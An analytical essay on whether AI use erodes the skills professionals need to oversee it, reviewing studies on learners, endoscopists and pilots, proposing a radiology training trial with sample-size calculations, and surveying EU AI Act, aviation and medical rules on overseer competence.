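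The pupils in this experiment didn't choose which version they used, so it is better evidence than the comparison of six groups of developers that the way people use AI affects what they learn. It also gives some support to Wachter's preference for tools that make trainees produce an answer before helping them. But it gives a school that wants better maths results no reason to prefer the tutor to pencil and paper. The school might still choose the tutor if pupils would otherwise use a plain chatbot at home.

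It is hard to say how far this applies to professionals. A resident on a ward has stronger reasons to learn than a teenager doing practice problems, but less time to do it. The test also measured whether pupils could solve the problems, not whether they could spot mistakes in a chatbot's solutions.

### Experiments that point the other way

Other researchers have got different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. In trials with 1,222 people in total, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but showed no detectable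 difference in what they had learned.

These results conflict less than they appear to. In the first experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The developers divided in the same way. As with the developers, people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the results.

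One way around this is to randomly vary how expensive AI help is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheap. Between the first round and a later round without AI, the rate at which people earned rewards rose by 1.95 in the no-AI group, 1.66 in the expensive-AI group and 1.32 in the cheap-AI group. This order is consistent with easy help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak at best because the difference between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

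None of these experiments can show never-skilling in the full sense, which would require people to go on missing the practice for years with nothing else making up for it. The experiments lasted from about an hour to a few sessions, and a developer who learned little about Trio during one could still learn it properly later.

In Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), *From More to Better*, data scientists from universities and technology companies share a concern that AI will automate the tasks through which junior analysts used to acquire judgement. A junior can now get a working database query without understanding the data or recognising when the result might mislead. They suggest that colleagues meet to review AI-generated analyses. Their concern is informed opinion, though, and the evidence they cite for it is Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

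### A year on the wards

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study with hopeful findings, lasted much longer. It followed medical students at three Chinese universities through 12 months of hospital rotations. Supervised by senior doctors, the students used software that marks findings on scans and software that suggests diagnoses from patient records. Of the 450 students who began the study, 372 completed questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year. The questionnaires covered their participation in AI-assisted diagnosis, their AI literacy and their critical thinking.

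Students who participated more at the start had higher critical thinking scores later. Simply comparing the two would be misleading, because good critical thinkers may be keener to use the software in the first place. Yang and colleagues therefore used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each later score from all the earlier ones. In simplified form, one of its equations is:

critical thinking at 6 months = a × critical thinking at the start + b × AI participation at the start + c × AI literacy at the start + other factors

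The number a measures how far students stay as they were. The number b, called a cross-lagged path, is above zero if students who participated more ended up with higher scores than their own starting scores would predict. It was 0.234 over the first six months. Over the whole year the total association was 0.237, so a student one standard deviation above average in participation scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in critical thinking, other things being equal.

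The students may have differed in other ways that affected the result. A conscientious student might both engage more with the AI software and improve faster, and the model can't adjust for conscientiousness if nobody measured it. The influence may also run in both directions, since students with higher critical thinking scores at the start went on to participate slightly more (0.089).

Everyone in the study used AI, so there is no comparison group of students who did the same rotations without it. The average critical thinking score rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale over the year. The software could have caused the rise, or a year spent with patients and senior doctors could have. The students might have improved more without AI.

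The measurements are a bigger problem. The students were not tested on their reasoning but rated it themselves, by their agreement with statements such as "I monitor my reasoning processes during diagnostic decision-making". The participation questionnaire also asked how critically they evaluated AI recommendations before using them. Students who think of themselves as critical will therefore score well on both, so the scores will be correlated even if the software taught them nothing. The Turkish pupils' misplaced optimism is another reason to test reasoning directly.

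Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues argue that participation improves critical thinking partly by building AI literacy. Participation predicted later AI literacy with a coefficient of 0.341, and AI literacy predicted later critical thinking with a coefficient of 0.289, so the indirect effect should be their product, about 0.099. The paper reports 0.142. It also reports that this route accounts for 38% of the total association of 0.237, but 0.142 would be 60% and 0.099 would be 42%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as figures from slightly different versions of the model. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the claim that AI literacy explains part of the association deserves less confidence than the association itself.

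A later survey of medical students, *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning* (Wei and Wang, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It measured dependence on AI, meaning a habit of letting it do thinking that students could do themselves. More dependent students later reported weaker critical thinking (β = −0.379) and weaker clinical reasoning (β = −0.320). These are self-reports too. The survey measured critical thinking only once, after dependence, so perhaps weaker thinkers became dependent on AI, rather than dependence weakening their thinking.

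The two studies are compatible because they measured different behaviour. Students score high on Yang's questionnaire if they use AI often and think about what it tells them, and on Wei and Wang's if they use it to avoid thinking. A hospital that records only its trainees' hours with the software couldn't distinguish these two kinds of use.

### Supervision or engagement?

The *npj Digital Medicine* editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares Yang's study with the trial by Teng and colleagues, in which misleading AI explanations lowered medical students' accuracy and correct ones didn't help. It offers two explanations for the difference. One is that senior doctors supervised Yang's students, while Teng's worked unsupervised. The other is that Yang's students worked through real cases with the software, while Teng's read finished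 explanations during a test, and people may learn less from fluent answers that leave them nothing to do.

Both ideas are sensible, but the two studies can't test them because the studies differ in almost everything, including the students' stage of training, the software, and what the researchers measured and how. Teng tested how students performed while they could see AI explanations, which reveals little about what they would learn from a year of using AI, so both results could be true.

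The editorial also gets Yang's study wrong in two places. The 38% is about AI literacy, but the editorial presents it as a sign that supervision isn't enough by itself. The study can't show how much supervision contributed, because every student had it. Yang and colleagues found the benefit weaker for students with performance-oriented goals, who cared more about looking competent than about learning, but the editorial describes it as weaker for students without such goals.

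Of the two explanations, active engagement has more support, and that support comes from outside medicine. It fits the results from the developers, the experiments by Contractor and Liu, and above all the Turkish school, where a tool that withheld answers did far less damage than one that supplied them. Supervision might work mainly by forcing engagement, since it's harder for a trainee to copy a diagnosis when a senior doctor asks how he reached it. If so, supervisors who only sign off trainees' reports wouldn't help much. A teaching hospital could find out by giving all its trainees the same software, regularly questioning a randomly chosen half about their cases, and testing everyone without AI at the end of the year.

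### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Experienced professionals face the other problem, deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video, but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. Each doctor had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

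Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they started using the software, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

The study only compares two periods, so something other than AI may explain the six-point difference. The patients in the second period may have been healthier. Detection rates vary a lot between groups of patients and hospitals. In two trials that Sánchez describes, doctors without AI found adenomas in 40.4% and 20.3% of patients, so a modest change in who comes for a colonoscopy could produce a difference of six points. The Polish centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been hurried and missed more adenomas. Sánchez classes this kind of evidence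 as a "signal" for researchers to test, not an established effect.

The study could have been better designed by having the centres start using the software at different, randomly chosen dates. Detection rates at the centres still waiting would then have shown whether detection was falling even without the software.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have got used to waiting for a mark to appear and so searched less actively when the AI was off. The breast-screening readers who looked less at cancers the AI hadn't marked did something similar, but with the AI on. A habit like that might disappear after a few days without the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether detection recovers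 over a doctor's first twenty or thirty unaided examinations.

The software does help while it is on. In the first of those two trials, with 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in the second from 20.3% to 29.1%. A patient may well be better off with a somewhat deskilled doctor and working software than with a sharp doctor alone. But software sometimes misses growths, and a doctor who has stopped searching is less likely to find them. So an overseer's own skill still matters when the software is always on, and it matters most in the cases where the software fails.

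### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots on routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the level of automation, graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

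The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the usual displays and automation, they more often lost track of where the aircraft was, failed to work out which navigation step came next, or didn't recognise that an instrument had failed.

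Bainbridge expected operators' control of the plant to become clumsy after long spells of watching, but these pilots' manual skills had held up fairly well. The skills that had declined, such as recognising a failed instrument, were closer to judgement. Overseeing AI takes a very similar skill, because the overseer has to notice when something normally reliable is wrong.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these thinking skills if they stay actively involved while the automation flies, for example by following the aircraft's position in their heads. This resembles the findings on learning, where people who kept thinking while using the AI seemed to lose little. Again, the researchers didn't assign pilots to stay involved or to daydream. The group was also small, and the researchers tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so they couldn't measure how good each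 pilot had once been.

### After the pass mark

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots learned the basic skills of their jobs long before they used today's automation. The evidence that their skills later declined isn't conclusive, but if they did decline, requiring trainees to pass a test isn't enough. There is also no good evidence that someone who has learned to work without AI will always be able to do so.

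A trainee who never learned to read scans is still worse off than a specialist who has become rusty. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and a rusty specialist may remember that there is something to look for. So learning the skill before using AI can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last, but there has to be a plan for maintaining it over the following thirty years.

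The usual proposal is for professionals to work regularly without AI, but its supporters seldom mention the risk to patients. If the software finds adenomas in an extra 9 to 14 patients per hundred, as it did in the two trials, then on every day it is switched off, some patients will leave with growths it would have caught. Most of the extra adenomas in the trial with the larger gain were small, but a hospital would still have to explain to those patients why their doctor had switched the software off to practise.

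Radiologists can practise their own judgement more easily. They can read old scans for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis, or read each new scan before the software shows its marks, and patients lose at most a little time. Doctors doing colonoscopies can't easily judge for themselves first, because the marks appear while they are still looking. They would need to practise on recorded procedures or, like pilots, in a simulator. The pilots' results suggest that such sessions should include instrument failures as well as smooth manual flying, and, for doctors, growths that the software has left unmarked without warning as well as obvious ones.

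## Does the order of learning matter?

A rule that trainees must work without AI before they use it assumes that order matters. Most experiments on AI and learning can't test this, because they compare people who had AI with people who didn't. A few give everyone AI, but have some people start alone and others start with help. Nearly all of these vary the order within one short task.

### A council decision in ten or thirty minutes

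Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 American adults to imagine sitting on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had to write an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

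The researchers randomly varied how long participants had (10 or 30 minutes) and when they could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents. Some could use it for the first third of the time, some for the final third, some throughout and some never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

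| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who started with the chatbot wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started alone wrote better ones when they had 30. A reversal this large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001), although it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in essay scores that the other factors in the analysis don't explain.

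The fairest test of order is to compare the people who had the chatbot for the first third with those who had it for the final third, because both groups had it for the same length of time. Zhi and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 points for essay scores. People with early access therefore scored about 0.66 standard deviations higher than people with late access when both groups had 10 minutes, and about 0.43 lower when both had 30. The 10-minute difference was statistically significant, but no two groups with 30 minutes had significantly different essay scores. So the experiment gives good evidence that the best order depends on how much time people have, but weaker evidence that starting alone improves essays when there is plenty of time.

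Recall depended mostly on whether people had AI at all. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it, by about 0.6 standard deviations. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer documents (34% against 44%), which matters more for oversight. The difference in recall between early and late access was small and not significant.

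People who started with the chatbot mostly didn't ask it to write the essay for them. Those who had 30 minutes most often used it to verify or clarify points. But people who had it throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. Zhi and colleagues suspect that even a sensible first question can anchor people's sense of what matters to the AI's answer.

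With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, which was the one clear benefit of late access. Both groups made about the same number of arguments. One participant wrote an essay, asked the chatbot for pros and cons, and then added the financial advantages of accepting the offer. Similarly, Nguyen wants junior doctors to form a view before the AI challenges it.

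But late access worked poorly for people in a hurry. When given 10 minutes, the late-access group had the lowest average score, and 38% of its members barely used the chatbot or avoided it. A hospital that makes its staff answer first without giving them more time could have the same problem.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about oversight. In their tests, Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document, so participants probably had few AI errors to catch. They also chose a task that required little background knowledge, so the results can't show whether order matters less for experts.

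### Trying before looking

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested how order affects learning rather than performance. In their first experiment, 1,200 participants practised school-level maths problems. Some tried each problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Some also got an explanation from a language model. Everyone then answered new, similar questions without help.

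People learned more from explanations than from answers alone, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. But people who read the explanation before trying also tended to do better than those who saw only answers. This suggests that early help does not necessarily prevent learning, which fits the results from the Turkish school, where a tutor that withheld answers did little harm.

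In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested explanations that contained arithmetic errors or wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the right answer. Learning from a flawed explanation doesn't mean that people noticed the flaw, however. In a talk, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, described another experiment in which people used AI search to choose between cars and "basically didn't notice" its mistakes.

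Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to write ideas supporting a health claim, for example that urine can worsen a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The first group's ideas overlapped more with the AI's (d = 0.75, where d is the difference in standard deviations). People in that group also felt less ownership of the result and less confident in their creativity.

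Some of that overlap follows from the design, since the other group had to write three ideas before the AI could influence them. That group also produced more ideas, an average of 5.6 against 3.9, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Its ideas weren't significantly more varied. Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, which is close to the opposite of what an overseer has to do.

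### What lasts after the task

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, seem to test this over a longer period. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over three sessions, with each person using a language model, a search engine or no tool throughout. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions. Those who had used the language model wrote without any tool, and those who had written without a tool used the language model.

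Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports hints that people who had relied on the chatbot first showed relatively low brain engagement even after they lost access to it. This may support working alone first, but the two groups had different tools in the fourth session, so comparing them mixes the effect of what they had done before with the effect of what they were using at the time. A fifth session in which everyone wrote under the same conditions would have made the comparison fairer.

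The session had only 18 people, so it could at most suggest an idea for a larger study. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the results. Kosmyna also told Scientific American that the study can't show whether habitual use of chatbots changes how people think.

In a larger study of fact-checking, researchers did test people again, about eight days later. They had randomly assigned 552 adults to see the AI's answer first, to see evidence first, or to practise. The later test detected no advantage for people who had seen the evidence first (Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*). Trattner considers the result too uncertain to show that the two orders are equally good. Starting with one's own judgement may help only on the tasks where people do it. If so, a radiologist would have to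 read each scan before seeing the software's marks throughout her career, because doing so only in training wouldn't protect her later.

### Failing before the lesson

Education researchers have much more evidence on a related question, whether students should try a problem before or after being taught how to solve it. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a significant, moderate advantage for trying the problem first. Kapur, who also argued that AI makes foundational knowledge more valuable, calls this approach "productive failure". Students usually don't find the full solution, but the attempt makes them use what they already know, and they can then see what their solution lacked.

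According to Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, the advantage of trying first didn't hold for second and fifth graders. Teaching first works just as well for procedures, such as calculating a standard deviation. Trying first seems to help when students have to understand why a procedure works or apply it to a new kind of problem, which is closer to what overseers do. However, the evidence comes mostly from secondary school and university students, and the comparison doesn't involve AI.

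Productive failure gives some support to teaching foundations first, because it suggests that people benefit from struggling before they get help, and a student who asks a chatbot immediately misses that struggle. But it also counts against one version of the proposal, in which students learn the principles of good judgement in a classroom and apply them to AI output later. It suggests giving trainees some AI output early, letting them miss some of the errors, and then teaching them why they missed them. Hayden and colleagues did the reverse when they gave medical students a lecture on AI's limitations before the case. A degree programme doesn't have to commit to one order, since a teacher could change it within one afternoon.

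### Calculators

Mısır likened his rule to the way schools introduce calculators, which researchers have studied for decades. Ellington combined 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) and 54 in a further analysis published in 2003. The later analysis found that pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were an integral part of their maths education.

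An earlier review of 79 studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) found that calculators improved basic problem-solving skills in every grade except the fourth. That exception could mean that young children need to practise by hand first, but one grade is weak evidence. These reviews also mainly compare pupils who used calculators with pupils who didn't. They suggest that a tool need not ruin a skill, but they don't show whether pupils should learn the skill before they use the tool.

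There are also good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to AI:

- A calculator gives the right answer if the pupil presses the right keys, so she mostly has to check her own input. A chatbot can give a wrong answer to a perfectly good question.
- A pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide. A chatbot can choose the method, carry it out and explain it, so it can displace much more of the practice.
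- A rough estimate often exposes a calculator mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. It won't expose an omission from a patient's history.
- Teachers can collect the calculators before a test or a lesson. They have much less control over chatbots on students' phones.

The comparison works better for software that does one narrow job reliably, such as measuring a tumour that a radiologist has already found. It works badly for a system that drafts the whole report.

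### From one task to a curriculum

People often do better when they start a task alone, but these findings may not justify keeping AI from medical students in their first years, because the benefits probably arise in different ways. Starting a task alone lets people form their own view before the AI can influence it, while starting a curriculum without AI is supposed to give students the knowledge to form a good view, which takes much longer than 20 minutes to acquire.

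Either could matter without the other, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. Qin's experiment shows how easily people could confuse them. All 60 participants practised prompting for five minutes before the main task, so even those who started it alone had already learned to use the tool.

The order of learning may also have a different effect over a three-year programme than in a half-hour experiment, where participants have no time to forget the first part before finishing the second. Trainees who learn an AI tool early in a long programme may forget the details or find that the hospital has replaced it, but they also get more months of practice with AI. The early difference between the groups might grow, or it might disappear once everyone has had the same teaching.

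None of these experiments randomly assigned professionals to learn judgement before, after or alongside a tool, and the trials of AI-trained physicians didn't vary the training. Someone may have tested the order elsewhere, but the evidence here doesn't show whether a curriculum should teach judgement first.

### A trial that could settle it

A group of hospitals could test the question on new radiology residents. It would randomly assign them to three arms, each with 40 hours of teaching:

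1. Judgement first: 20 hours of reading scans without AI and getting feedback, then 20 hours on the software, covering both its controls and its typical errors.
2. Tools first: the same lessons in the opposite order.
3. Alongside: the same lessons, alternating every week.

Equal hours matter because a group that did better after 60 hours than another did after 40 might just have had more teaching. Using the same lessons makes the test of order fair, but it doesn't fully test the integrated view, whose supporters want a supervisor to teach judgement and AI use in the same conversation. A fourth group could spend its 40 hours on supervised cases taught this way. If it did best, the cause could be the teaching method rather than the order.

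The hospitals would also have to prevent the first group from using the software during that group's first 20 hours. Some residents might still consult a chatbot at home, and the researchers should record this as well as they can. They should compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some people break the rules.

A test on the last day of the course would give each group an advantage on whatever it had learned most recently, which would be the software for the first group and reading scans for the second. The researchers should therefore wait perhaps three months before testing everyone, and test them again after a year. Both tests need new cases, so that residents can't succeed by remembering old ones.

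Each resident might see 40 scans with the software's reading, without knowing that 10 of the readings are wrong. The errors should include both missed bleeds and harmless features marked as bleeds. Researchers could use the 30 correct readings to tell whether a resident has better judgement or just rejects more readings. They would report the share of errors that residents caught, the share of correct readings they rejected, and d′.

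Researchers should also give everyone some scans without the software. If the judgement-first group reads these better and also catches more of the software's errors, its advantage probably comes from skill at reading scans. If it catches more errors but reads no better alone, it may have learned to form its own view before looking at the software's output.

Trattner cautions that taking a test is itself practice, so the researchers need to give every group the same tests and should probably hold back the answers until after the last test. Trattner also cautions that finding no significant difference between the groups doesn't show that order is irrelevant. To show that, the researchers would have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and run a trial large enough to rule out anything bigger.

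Supporters of teaching foundations first should expect the first group to have the highest d′ after a year, while supporters of the integrated view should expect the third group to do at least as well as the first. Supporters of the design-first view would probably expect all three groups to have similar d′, with smaller differences between them than a better display or more time per scan would make for the same residents.

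### How many residents

Suppose that residents in one group catch 50% of the errors and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% in another. In the simplest version, each resident judges one wrong reading. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Their sum squared is 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference between p₁ and p₂ is 0.01. The result is 384.2, so each arm needs about 385 people.

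A trial with three arms would need 1,155 people. If the researchers want to compare every pair of arms and keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5%, the simplest correction raises the requirement to about 513 people per arm. With 50 people per arm, roughly the size of Zhi's groups, the trial could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 76%.

Giving each resident ten errors instead of one makes the trial more practical. But ten answers from one person provide less information than ten answers from ten people, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each person judges and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are to each other. Each arm needs about 73 residents if ρ is 0.1 and about 142 if it is 0.3. A small pilot could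 estimate ρ before the main trial.

The researchers should also give each resident a different set of errors from a large pool. If everyone judged the same ten, a group might do well only because its lessons happened to cover those mistakes. The researchers also need enough answers on the correct readings, since the calculation above covers only the errors.

Even 73 residents per arm means 219 in total, more than a single hospital is likely to train at once, so several would have to take part. The hospitals would need to teach these residents to read scans and use the software anyway, so most of the extra cost would come from preparing the test cases, controlling access to the software and persuading busy residents to return a year later.

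## What laws and professions require overseers to know

Regulators and professional bodies have written rules about oversight without evidence from a trial like that one. Most require competence, but few define or test it. Aviation rules are the main exception, and they also prescribe an order of learning.

### Five abilities in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Much medical software counts as high-risk too. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that gives the text as amended to July 2026, suppliers must provide such systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

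1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop, for example with a stop button.

The first two abilities are mostly AI literacy, and the third may also require domain expertise. The last two depend heavily on the software and on the overseer's authority. Article 14 mainly reflects the design-first view because it places the duty on the supplier. It does not require the radiologist to pass an exam, and suppliers must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

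A radiologist could have all five abilities and still override the system on the wrong scans. She can correctly interpret "87% probability of bleeding" without being able to tell whether there is a bleed. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since ChatGPT's standard warning didn't significantly change medical students' decisions. Green doubts that people can do the checking that oversight policies assume, and the same doubt applies to this list.

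Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If both reject 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, like reviewer A in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, together they reject 64% of the wrong matches and 19% of the right ones. This raises d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. The gain is smaller if the same blurry photograph misleads both of them.

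However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The waiver could remove the check in cases where a false match can put someone in jail, as happened in the wrongful arrest in Detroit after police used facial recognition.

### "Competence, training and authority"

Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This wording offers some support for all three views, because competence and training could come from a medical degree or from a course on the software, and authority and support are central to the design-first view.

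The article doesn't define "necessary". It sets no minimum training hours, qualification, test or order of learning, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could choose as overseer a radiologist with twenty years' experience and no AI training, or a recent graduate who has taken the supplier's course. It isn't clear whether a national authority would accept either.

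The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying both articles, and these may provide the answer. The regulation amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, so neither article applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

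Systems already in use on those dates will generally be exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A private hospital that keeps its current scan-reading software unchanged may therefore never have to meet Article 26 for it. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a caseworker's agency, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### A weaker duty to teach AI literacy

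Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. From February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff who used AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

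The European Union said it made the change because a strict obligation didn't suit every type of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission and national governments now have to help organisations meet the duty, partly by publishing practical examples.

National market surveillance authorities oversee compliance, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Before the amendment, Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gave 3 August 2026 as the date they would start enforcing Article 4. The weaker duty took effect on 27 July, a week before enforcement of the stricter one was due to begin.

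An inspector can now ask what an organisation did to develop its staff's AI literacy, but the organisation doesn't have to show that anyone reached a given standard. It must still take account of what its staff already know and how they will use the system. The European Commission advised in 2025 that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. But the alarming course that made reviewer B more suspicious would probably count as a measure to develop AI literacy, even though it didn't make B better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

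Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems than for people who only use AI in their jobs. Employers would document an assessment of each overseer's competence and review it at least once a year, or whenever the system changes. For other users, training records and a written explanation of how the training fits their role would be enough.

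Interface advises against certificates in AI literacy for now, because they could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. It cites a 2024 review that found validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public, but none for workplaces. Britain, however, gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete short courses developed by industry.

Interface's proposal would require overseers to know mostly about the system, including how to recognise malfunctions, detect bias and decide when to intervene. It doesn't list knowledge of the field, such as radiology or lending, perhaps because employers already require it. A written exam on bias and malfunctions wouldn't show whether an overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

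### How pilots qualify

The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, which is much more specific about what people must know. On the conventional route in Europe, a student first learns to fly a small aircraft, by looking outside and then by instruments. The student learns the automation of a particular airliner later, in a course called a type rating.

European rules set conditions for a pilot's first type rating on a two-pilot aircraft, including 70 hours in command of an aeroplane, a qualification to fly multi-engine aircraft on instruments, exams in airline-level theory, and a course on working as a crew. An examiner then tests the pilot, who generally has to hold altitude within 100 feet. Airline pilots then take regular simulator checks, usually twice a year.

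This applies the foundations-first view by setting a specific standard that pilots must meet before they proceed. Wachter's "decent" and Mısır's "secure" are vaguer standards. But altitude is easy to measure, and staying within 100 feet of the target tests how well a pilot operates the aircraft. There is no equally simple measure of how well a pilot notices that the automation has gone wrong.

The multi-crew pilot licence differs from the conventional route. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, introduced it in 2006 to train people directly for the co-pilot's seat of an airliner. In Europe the course includes at least 240 hours of actual and simulated flight, in four phases:

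1. Core flying skills in a real aeroplane.
2. Instrument flying and an introduction to working as a crew.
3. Crew operations in a fast, multi-engine turbine aircraft, usually in a simulator.
4. Training for a specific airliner.

These students begin crew work much earlier and don't need the 70 hours in command before their first type rating. Instructors assess them throughout the course. This is close to the integrated view, although the students still start with basic flying. The licence is also narrower, since it qualifies them as co-pilots but doesn't by itself let them fly alone commercially.

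Comparing pilots from the two routes would not settle the question of order. Airlines often select the students for the multi-crew course, and the routes also differ in simulator time, solo flying and teaching methods. Any of these could explain a difference between the graduates.

### Flying by hand after the licence

Regulators have also worried that pilots' manual skills might decline over time. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert reporting that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice that year.

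Airlines can ignore advice, but American rules now require their pilots to train in simulators on flying by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and during departures and arrivals. Simulator training preserves these skills without putting passengers at risk, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

Airline pilots are strictly licensed and regularly checked, but the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand and lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well they monitored automation. The second gap is more worrying for oversight, because the pilots in Casner's simulator study had mostly kept their hand-flying skills but had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires.

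### Doctors answer for the decision

Medical regulators have mostly extended doctors' existing duties to cover AI. Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, whatever tools they use. Doctors must renew their licence to practise every five years, largely on the basis of annual appraisals. The process includes no standard test of whether they can catch an AI system's errors.

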